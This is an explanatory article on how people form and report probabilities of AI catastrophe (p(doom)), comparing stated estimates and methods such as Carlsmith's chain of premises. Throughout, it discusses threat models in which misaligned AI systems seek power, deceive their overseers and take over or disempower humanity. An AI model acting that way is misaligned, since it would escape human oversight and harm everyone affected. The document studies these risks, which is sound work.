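# How AI risk probabilities are formed, and what a single number hides

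## What does a single number for AI risk leave unsaid?

People who build, study or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that the technology will end in catastrophe, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term has no fixed definition, and there is no standard method for estimating the probability. Each person considers what AI systems may become able to do, whether their builders can control them, and how companies and governments will respond, then gives a single number.

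These totals reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post accusing it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The next day the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about that figure. Hinton called 10% not unreasonable and 1% very foolish. He said in the same answer that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans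 Within 10 Years?*).

A person can lack any method for computing a probability and still find some values absurd. But a number chosen this way provides very little information by itself, and a reader who wants to use it has to ask what it is a probability of.

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. For example, a commuter might have a 20% credence that her train will be late. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one claim assuming another is true. The commuter might think she has a 50% chance of missing a meeting if the train is late. Multiplying the two gives a 10% probability that the train is late and she misses the meeting. *Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so her 20% becomes 20/80, or 1 to 4. Odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where large differences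 look small as percentages. For example, 99% is 99 to 1, while 99.99% is 9,999 to 1.

Hubinger's figure is a credence and a *headline number*, the single overall probability a person gives for a bad outcome from AI. Two headline numbers are comparable only if the people who gave them had in mind the same outcome, by the same date, with the same assumptions about how hard humanity tries to prevent it. It also matters whether each person reports a private conclusion or one already adjusted for what everybody else thinks.

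### Which outcome

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that p(doom) can mean any of three outcomes, depending on the speaker. Human extinction is the narrowest. *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the future against human wishes, whether or not people die. *Existential catastrophe* is wider still, covering extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

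The press often conflates estimates of different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is the probability that every human dies within ten years, while the 10–25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the probability of a catastrophe for civilisation. One person could consistently hold both, but International Business Times describes them as different numbers on the same claim.

The outcomes of an AI takeover can differ widely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, averaged across the ways it could go, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He reasons that AI systems with all the power and no interest in humans would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But systems misaligned enough to seize control might still care a little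 about keeping people alive, or might expect some other powerful party to reward them for it. Greenblatt attributes extinction to the takeover if it happens within 300 years, though he expects most of the deaths within a few years.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with these conditional figures. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly 9% for a takeover that ends in extinction. A journalist could accurately report his estimate of AI risk as either 35% or 9%, depending on whether "risk" means takeover or extinction.

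Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, made the fullest attempt to keep the outcomes separate. In 2023 he said on a podcast that there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai reported this under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which gave only the top of the range and left out his description of the outcome. After seeing people misread his podcast numbers, Christiano wrote separate answers to the different questions people might be asking. In those answers, he used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete.

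| Outcome | Christiano's credence in 2023 | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

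The figures in the table run from 7% to 46%, and each is a fair answer to someone who asks Christiano for "the risk from AI". The largest is more than twice the takeover figure because it includes 15 percentage points for futures in which AI doesn't take control and there is no mass death, but people ruin their prospects in some other way during a period of very fast change. One reader, who put the chance of irreversible damage at 80–90%, had believed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and found that they disagreed much less than he had thought.

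More detailed estimates can also be misread. Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that a takeover kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 11%. On his view, then, at least half of takeovers would kill most people, since some could do so after the ten years. "Most humans" meant more than half, which is well short of extinction. Christiano warned that his answers vary from day to day, did not claim precision, and said he had been loose about the difference between most humans dying and all humans dying. Another researcher, who answered the same list with his own figures, reserved 33% for futures that fit none of his categories, a possibility that hardly any headline number includes.

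### By when

Hubinger's claim includes a ten-year deadline, which is easily lost. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives the deadline as within the next decade, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which moves it from 2036 to around 2030.

A percentage without a date can also hide a change in when someone expects a disaster. *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Hinton saying on *Newsnight* that he used to think such a disaster might come within thirty to fifty years, later ten to twenty, and now perhaps ten or fewer. If a person keeps to 10% while the period shrinks, the risk in each year goes up. Spread evenly, 10% is about 0.26% a year over forty years and about 1% a year over ten.

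In October Hinton gave the *Guardian* a different figure, 10–20%, for extinction in the coming decades. The Chinese technology site DoNews relays the interview in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* and reports that it was prompted by a complaint from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything and that he gives a number to convey that the danger is serious, just as a 10% chance of rolling over would stop anyone from getting into a car. That is a reasonable use of a number, but it makes his figures a poor basis for arithmetic. He would probably not want his two answers taken so literally as to imply that at least half of the risk over several decades falls in the first ten years.

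Some risk estimates cover a period that starts with an event rather than on a fixed date. Christiano's 20% in the 2023 list covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so turning it into a probability for, say, 2040 also requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. His September 2026 forecast for the full automation of AI research, a milestone on the way, ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*.

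How much two people disagree about AI risk can change when both the outcome and the date in the question change. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commentator who criticised those figures gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The critic's estimate for doom is five times Buterin's, but they nearly agree on extinction by 2050. This is because they differ on how likely extinction by 2050 is if doom occurs. Buterin's figures imply a chance of at least three in four, and the critic's imply about one in six.

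### How much effort at prevention

Christiano's 22% for takeover allowed for people doing their best to prevent it. When asked about the risk if nobody made any effort, he said takeover by systems that humans build would be about 50% likely, compared with the 15% in his list. He added that eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely if the neglect continued indefinitely. His 22% therefore depends in good part on what he expects people and institutions to do. Someone who shared his view of the machines but expected nothing useful from governments and companies would put the 15% figure at about 50%.

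He also doubted that "no effort" describes a possible world. Companies want products that work, and it is hard to say where ordinary quality control ends and safety policy begins. The person questioning him had his own figure, above 95%, but it was conditional on whatever people try turning out to be insufficient. That condition already assumes much of the failure, so a high figure is less surprising. Christiano still thought the gap reflected a real disagreement about how hard the technical problem is.

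Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also holds a conditional view that has been reported without its condition. International Business Times gives his view as near-certainty, but he and Nate Soares argue in their book that everyone dies *if* someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. That claim doesn't cover the probability that nobody builds it, and he campaigns for a halt.

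A larger exercise deliberately varied the assumption. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the areas they knew. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new measures aimed at AI, and once assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

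The estimates were much lower with mitigation than under business as usual. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, hacking or weapons design, the average probability of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to 12%. For weapons and cyberattacks it fell from 21% to 12%, and for misaligned AI by eight points to 9%. The largest of these falls was for competitive dynamics, the race between developers, from 16.6% to 7%, or from odds of about 1 to 5 to about 1 to 13. The number of risks at 10% or more fell from 18 of 24 to five, and none fell below 5%.

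The direction of that change is solid, since expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but its size is less certain. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation scenario in one sentence because a concrete budget might have anchored people on a number that meant little to them. They acknowledge that different experts may have pictured quite different policies, and that the higher risks had more room to fall. The study is therefore good evidence that the assumption about effort matters, but weak evidence about how much any particular policy would achieve.

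In this study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so its results are not evidence about extinction. Scribner nevertheless reproduces them as a chart in an article on how AI could kill everyone. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Readers also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because one disaster could count under several headings and the risks are likely to rise and fall together.

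Christiano's recent statements about AI risk depend on the same condition. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but gave no percentage. Two months later, in a series of public lectures reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk of takeover within three years high. He said that no quantitative model or reference class (a set of similar past cases to count) supports any such figure. He thought takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. With realistic policy responses, he hoped the risk would be much lower, but still called it exceptionally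 high.

The coin flip is close to the 50% that he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort. The date has moved most. On a podcast that same month, he put the risk over the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press on at full speed without precautions that would slow them down, according to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). Conditions like these tend to get lost when people repeat an estimate. Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures, first describes the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant extra precautions, but a few lines later speaks simply of driving it down from 50%.

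### Whose judgement the number contains

Suppose a researcher works through the arguments and reaches a p(doom) of 40%, but several colleagues she respects say 5% on the same evidence. She can't answer their arguments, and she knows that predictions of disaster have often been wrong, so she settles on 15%. She could honestly give either 40% or 15% as her p(doom). The 40% is her *inside view*, the estimate from her own reasoning before she gives any weight to what others think. The 15% is her *all-things-considered credence*, which also accounts for others' views, base rates (how often comparable things have happened before) and her own possible errors.

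When someone gives a probability for AI risk, a listener needs to know whether it is her inside view, based on her own reasoning, or her all-things-considered credence, which also takes other people's opinions into account. An inside view is better for finding where two people's arguments differ, while an all-things-considered credence is a better guide to what she would bet on. If people have already shifted their estimates towards one another's, anyone who collects those estimates and treats each as separate evidence is counting the same few opinions several times.

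Public statements rarely show whether a probability is someone's inside view or has been adjusted towards other people's opinions. Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thinks the risk is above 10%, which sounds like an inside view but could equally be where he ended up after listening to his colleagues. The phrase "all-things-considered" is ambiguous too. When a reader asked in 2023 whether the numbers in Christiano's list allowed for efforts at prevention, the answer was that they were all-things-considered estimates. Christiano used the phrase in the same way in his 2026 lectures, to mean that he was taking realistic policy into account. This usage doesn't show how far he had moved towards other people's opinions. He did advise his readers in 2023 not to defer to his 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, the one figure with a real connection to his job, and still less to his other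 figures.

### The spread of stated numbers in 2026

Those gaps affect how to read the range of public estimates. Scribner reports an estimate of 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and about 20% for Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, declines to give a number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The table lists some of the estimates, along with the conditions attached to them in these reports.

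| Who | Figure | Outcome | By when | Effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom" | open | open |
| Christiano, November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | open | the fastest and easiest path |
| Median of 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | open |
| Musk | about 20% | "doom" | open | open |
| Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe for civilisation | open | open |
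| Hubinger | over 10% | all humans killed | ten years | open |

The 59 leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

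The respondents here all answered the same question, which specified the outcome and the date, but they interpreted it differently. One put extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment a significant possibility that would not necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. These differences in interpretation must account for some of the spread between 5% and 95%, but the published answers don't show how much.

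The attendees are also a selected group. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of working on it, and the figures come only from attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly. One critic added that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion within the field, and an organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The 25% fairly represents what this circle believes. Surveys of AI researchers in general cover a much wider population, though their results change with the wording of the question.

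## How do people combine many considerations into one probability?

One of the safety leaders who answered in February 2026 could have reached 25% by any of several quite different calculations. People turn their judgements about AI into a single probability in five main ways, each based on its own assumption.

### Multiplying a chain of premises

Some people list the claims that must all be true for a disaster to happen, estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiply. These claims are the *premises* of the argument. For three premises A, B and C, the rule is:

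P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a chain that both supporters and critics still use. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with faulty objectives seize power from humanity by 2070. It concentrates on what Carlsmith called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what they would gain from having power over people.

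| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 people will be able to build APS systems, at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
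| 4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs that lead them, because of their faulty objectives, to seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking will grow until, in total, it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

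He explained some of his figures in more depth than others. The 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He left a 20% chance that the second was false, because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without anything that plans like an agent. For the third, he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but thought ordinary testing would expose many of the dangerous ones before anyone wanted to deploy them. He put the fifth at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from losing control of the world. He said he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

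Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the premises are closely related, as long as each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith wrote that his credence in the fourth premise goes up a lot once he assumes the second and third, because people are then probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting. If someone estimated the fourth premise without assuming the earlier ones, the product would no longer be the probability of the whole path.

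The product also covers only the path its premises describe. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his 5% as a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and said he would add a percentage point or two for cases outside the premises. He left out other disasters, such as people using AI to take power for themselves. He also knew of the objection that long chains bias the total downward, so he wrote a version with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was trying to keep his answers consistent between versions.

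In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the premises, but modest increases would be enough. Raising each of the first five by five or ten percentage points, to 75%, 85%, 50%, 75% and 50%, gives 11%. When he entered his own low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

A chain like this lets a critic show exactly where they disagree. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) attacks the argument for the third and fourth premises, that many different AI systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He replies that an agent doesn't pursue everything that would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.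 By this reasoning, AI systems would disempower humanity only if they cared so little about the consequences that they would accept them in exchange for power.

Thorstad doesn't put a number on this, but a reader who halved the probabilities of both premises because of it would get 1.3% instead of 5%. Thorstad also reports that when he asked GPT-4o, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a far more capable one would do when working alone for months, so his case depends mostly on the bank robbery argument.

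People can build the same kind of chain from the ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Doom requires all four to fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the probability of doom would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

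Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the model, that a person with no idea which protections will hold should assign doom a higher probability than it first appears, because the protections may fail together. For example, a world too divided to agree on a ban might also be bad at detecting dangerous systems. If the last protection then had an 80% chance of failing, the total probability of doom would be 10%.

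### Adding separate routes to disaster

A person who thinks there are many ways for AI to go wrong may not find a chain natural. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mentions that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had this concern about Carlsmith's argument. The alternative is to estimate each route separately and work out the chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the routes are independent, the formula is:

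P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

Suppose someone gives 10% to an AI takeover, 5% to a pandemic that terrorists design with AI, and 8% to a permanent dictatorship that AI makes possible. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92, or 79%, so the chance of at least one is 21%. But they might have a common cause, such as a reckless race between countries, which would make them more likely to happen together and lower the total. If the pandemic and the dictatorship could only happen in worlds that also have a takeover, the total would be 10%. Adding the figures gives 23%, which is correct only if no two of the three can happen together.

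One way to avoid the problem is to define the routes so that they can't overlap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has this formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. Doom follows if the AI is badly aligned (p₃), or if it is well aligned but people can't correct it (p₄). The calculation multiplies the probabilities along each route and then adds the two results. The second route includes a factor of (1 − p₃) because it covers only cases where the AI is well aligned. With values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20% for p₁ to p₄, the two routes contribute 12% and 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%.

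*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against estimating all AI risk with a single multiplication of probabilities. Misaligned systems, deliberate misuse and careless competition have different causes and different safeguards, so blocking one does not necessarily block the others. The paper does not estimate a probability.

Listing several routes to disaster can also mislead. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Gregory Lewis, who has experience of forecasting tournaments, pointed out that it is easy to list several routes, judge each one not too improbable, and conclude that disaster must be very likely. He said good forecasters often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen.

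### Updating odds by likelihood ratios

A person can also start with a probability and adjust it for each new consideration. The size of each adjustment is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The formula uses odds:

new odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Someone might start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She reads about experiments in which AI models deceived their overseers, and thinks these results are four times as probable if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. A researcher she respects then says he is alarmed, which she considers three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe. Finally, the major governments agree on strict testing, which she considers half as probable in such a world. Multiplying her starting odds by 4, 3 and 1/2 gives 6 to 19, or 24%.

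Then she learns that the researcher is alarmed mainly because he read about the same experiments. His announcement adds little to what she already knew, so its ratio should be about 1.2.

| After considering | Researcher as separate evidence | Researcher mostly repeating the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 19 (5%) | 1 to 19 (5%) |
| Experiments | × 4 = 4 to 19 (17%) | × 4 = 4 to 19 (17%) |
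| Researcher's alarm | × 3 = 12 to 19 (39%) | × 1.2 = 4.8 to 19 (20%) |
| Agreement on testing | × ½ = 6 to 19 (24%) | × ½ = 2.4 to 19 (11%) |

More than half of her 24% came from counting the same evidence twice. Each ratio has to measure only what a consideration adds to the ones before it, just as the probability of each premise in a chain has to be estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. This is hard for AI risk because many opinions are based on the same few experiments and essays. Double counting can also push the number down. For example, someone might lower their estimate because economists are calm, and again because investors are, even though the investors were listening to the economists.

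People often use this method without any numbers. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Carlsmith's draft, asked what extra evidence we would expect to see if AI doom were likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if humans were much worse at coordinating, there would have been a nuclear war after the Second World War, aeroplanes would crash far more often and unions would never have worked. He added that if intelligent agents naturally sought power, people would take fewer holidays and spend more time getting rich.

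Shah's observations are evidence against doom because they are somewhat more probable if the risk is low, but he didn't say how much more. Airline safety is some evidence about human institutions, but when the question is about machines that don't exist yet, two reasonable people could easily give it likelihood ratios of 0.9 and 0.5.

### Averaging over world pictures

Several premises may depend on the same unknown. Christiano made this point in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft. If most of the uncertainty is about how hard and how competently people are trying to do something, that affects every step, and it is more productive to think about it directly. One way to do so is to describe a few possible worlds, estimate the risk in each, and average the risks according to how likely each world is:

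P(catastrophe) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

The weights w are the person's credences in the worlds, and the values r are the risks in each.

| World picture | Weight | Risk if it is correct | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an ordinary technology, and people fix its faults as they appear | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Alignment is difficult but companies and governments take it seriously | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
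| Alignment is very hard and developers are racing | 20% | 70% | 14 points |

The total is 17.5%, a weighted average that doesn't match the risk in any one picture. Four fifths of it comes from the third picture, which this person considers the least likely. Ruling out that picture would bring her total down to about 4%, while deciding that the first picture carried no risk would lower it by only half a point. A critic who wants to change her mind should therefore ask about the 20% probability she gives the third picture and the 70% risk she assigns within it.

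The average is right only if the pictures don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The second condition is harder to meet. Grossi argues that uncertainty about which states of the world are possible affects any estimate of doom. If a forecaster has left out a picture, its weight has gone to the others, and she can't tell whether the missing picture's risk is closer to 1% or 70%.

### Starting from base rates and deferring to others

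If 2 out of 200 similar predictions of catastrophe had come true, the base rate would be 1%, and that would be the starting probability for the next one. A person might then decide that the argument about AI is much better than the usual one and multiply the odds by 10, which gives a probability of about 9%.

Bensinger objected to Carlsmith's 5% partly on the grounds that it is as confident a prediction as 95%. Christiano disagreed. He wrote that people building an AI that outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers them is a specific event, and most events that specific never happen. In his view, the only reason to take this one seriously is the argument for it, so the question is how likely that argument is to be right. He added that some of its steps might be very likely, such as people having strong incentives to build powerful AI.

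An estimate based on past cases depends on choosing the right cases to count. Predictions of technological doom have usually been wrong, but species that encountered a more capable competitor have often done badly, and AI risk could be compared to either group.

Deference works in a similar way, with other people's opinions in place of past cases. In its simplest form it is a weighted average:

final probability = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × others' estimate

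The researcher imagined earlier moved from 40% to 15% because her colleagues said 5%, which means she gave her own estimate a weight of about 29%. This weighting assumes that she knows how reliable her colleagues are compared with her, and that their estimate isn't already based on hers.

The forecaster's probability also depends on whose opinions she chooses. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Ryan Carey put AI safety researchers' estimates at about 30%, and put Carlsmith's estimate, a 2008 survey and two organisations' public estimates at about 3%. He thought bias could explain both numbers, because people who want to be taken seriously benefit from giving low estimates, and people who choose to work on AI safety were already worried.

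Carlsmith had the same doubt about himself, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who had chosen to work on it. Max Daniel, another commenter, noted that it is unclear even which direction to correct in. If everyone's estimate is a noisy guess at the truth, the people who become safety researchers are those who guessed too high, and an outsider's estimate should be lower than theirs. But if some people are better at noticing danger early, they would also join the field first, and their estimates would be more accurate than other people's.

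Carlsmith said he would raise his own probability if there were a scientific community as large and established as the one for climate change, with similarly good models and a clear account of the mechanism, that agreed on a higher risk. He would also raise it if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades in advance gave a probability above 5%.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

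People who choose different methods partly disagree about how far to trust any single line of reasoning. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, described two styles of reasoning. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, she considers the decision from many perspectives, some of them crude, and limits how much each can count according to how robust it is. He called a perspective robust, roughly, if its conclusion would stay the same after she learned more and thought about it better.

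His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the value of colonising space, then cuts the figure in turn by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for various doubts. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but that estimate was so large that the research charity may still look better. The cluster thinker treats the whole calculation as one shaky argument among several. She gives it the same influence whether it makes space research look ten or 100,000 times as good as vaccination, so expert opinion and the better record of vaccination charities can outweigh it.

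Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions, because one bad estimate or forgotten condition can make the result of a long chain badly wrong. His example was the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), which has ten steps, each given a probability of 50–80%. If one of those steps really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the final estimate would be useless. He also pointed out that successful forecasters usually combine several models, and that a drunk person with a seemingly excellent argument for jumping off a roof should distrust it even if she can't find the mistake.

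But Karnofsky also thought the world needed more sequence thinking. Other people can examine a chain of reasoning and say which step is wrong, which is difficult with a feeling that plans of this sort usually fail. Chains also lead to conclusions that people relying on conventional wisdom would rule out in advance. He had at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some views on which global catastrophic risks are most worrying, because he underestimated how much research had gone into them. His solution was to use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final decision.

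Yudkowsky argues for following an argument where it leads, in a passage Bensinger quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft. His example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in the 1930s gave only a 10% chance that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Yudkowsky argues that nothing in the physics justified such a low figure, and that Fermi should have taken the physics at face value. The example shows that caution can be wrong, but Yudkowsky chose it knowing how it turned out. A fair test would also include the many plausible arguments from the same period that led nowhere.

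Another commenter, Ben Pace, doubted that multiplying six probabilities was a good way to find the truth. He couldn't think of a writer he admired who had done it, and said that the blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, reached his conclusions by combining many small pieces of evidence. Carlsmith replied that people make arguments with many premises all the time but leave out the probabilities. He expected that most people who disagreed with his 5% would disagree with the premises rather than the method.

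Karnofsky claimed that cluster thinking produces better decisions, not more accurate beliefs, and said that it doesn't automatically turn a speculative probability into a very low one. A cluster thinker can find no fault with a chain of reasoning that gives a 40% p(doom) and still refuse to let it determine what she does. If she then says her p(doom) is 2%, she has gone further than his argument supports.

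### Why most numbers are mixtures

Almost nobody uses only one of these methods, because none of them is complete. A chain needs a probability for every premise but doesn't supply those probabilities. Updating the odds needs a starting point, which is usually a base rate or someone else's opinion.

Even Carlsmith's estimate, which he explained in unusual detail, combines several considerations. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, relying partly on expert opinion for the first, and would have added a percentage point or two for other routes. When he chose the premises' probabilities, he also tried to allow for his worried friends and for his view that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. He called this part of the process hazy, and a reader can't separate its effect from the rest. Someone who halves his 5% out of distrust of detailed visions may be making a correction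 he already made.

Most people explain their estimates in much less detail than Carlsmith, sometimes because they can't. When Karnofsky asked intelligent cluster thinkers why they believed something, they often gave a single unconvincing reason. He suspected that they were weighing many impressions that they couldn't list. Bensinger suspected that some people privately think the risk is 25% or 70%, worry that they will sound like cranks, and look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10%. He admitted that he was speculating about other people's motives and didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith.

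Bensinger's own statement was also hard to interpret. He had written that the world looks to him like one in which an AI catastrophe will happen by 2070. A commenter called Pablo asked whether this was a near-certain belief before allowing for other people's opinions, or a first impression that he might later revise far downward. Bensinger answered that he had no overall probability he felt confident about. But he put the risk at over 95% if the first AI systems able to match top scientists in two unrelated fields were as opaque as the models of 2020, and the world order hadn't already been overturned.

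Two people can also reach the same probability in different ways, and then the same news may give only one of them a reason to revise it. Suppose one person gets 5% from a chain of steps, raises it to 10% to allow for routes the chain leaves out, and then averages that with her colleagues' 30% to get 20%. Another thinks there is a 25% chance that the world is one where the risk is 80%, and almost no risk otherwise, which also comes to 20%. If the first person learned that her colleagues had all relied on the same mistaken paper, she would go back to 10%. The second would have no reason to change his estimate unless his 25% was also based on that paper.

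## What goes wrong when the risk is split into steps?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's tend to come out too low. He calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. With enough stages, this method makes almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen.

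Yudkowsky's argument makes three claims, which Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes in full before replying to them.

- People give a late stage the probability it seems to have today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. Even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it would.
- People avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give more than 11% to anything with ten stages. For an event that really has a 50% chance, six equally likely stages would need about 89% each, which sounds reckless to anyone who has read about overconfidence. A sceptic who wants a low total can also just add stages.
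- People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so that some of the listed stages aren't necessary.

### Silver's forecast for Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

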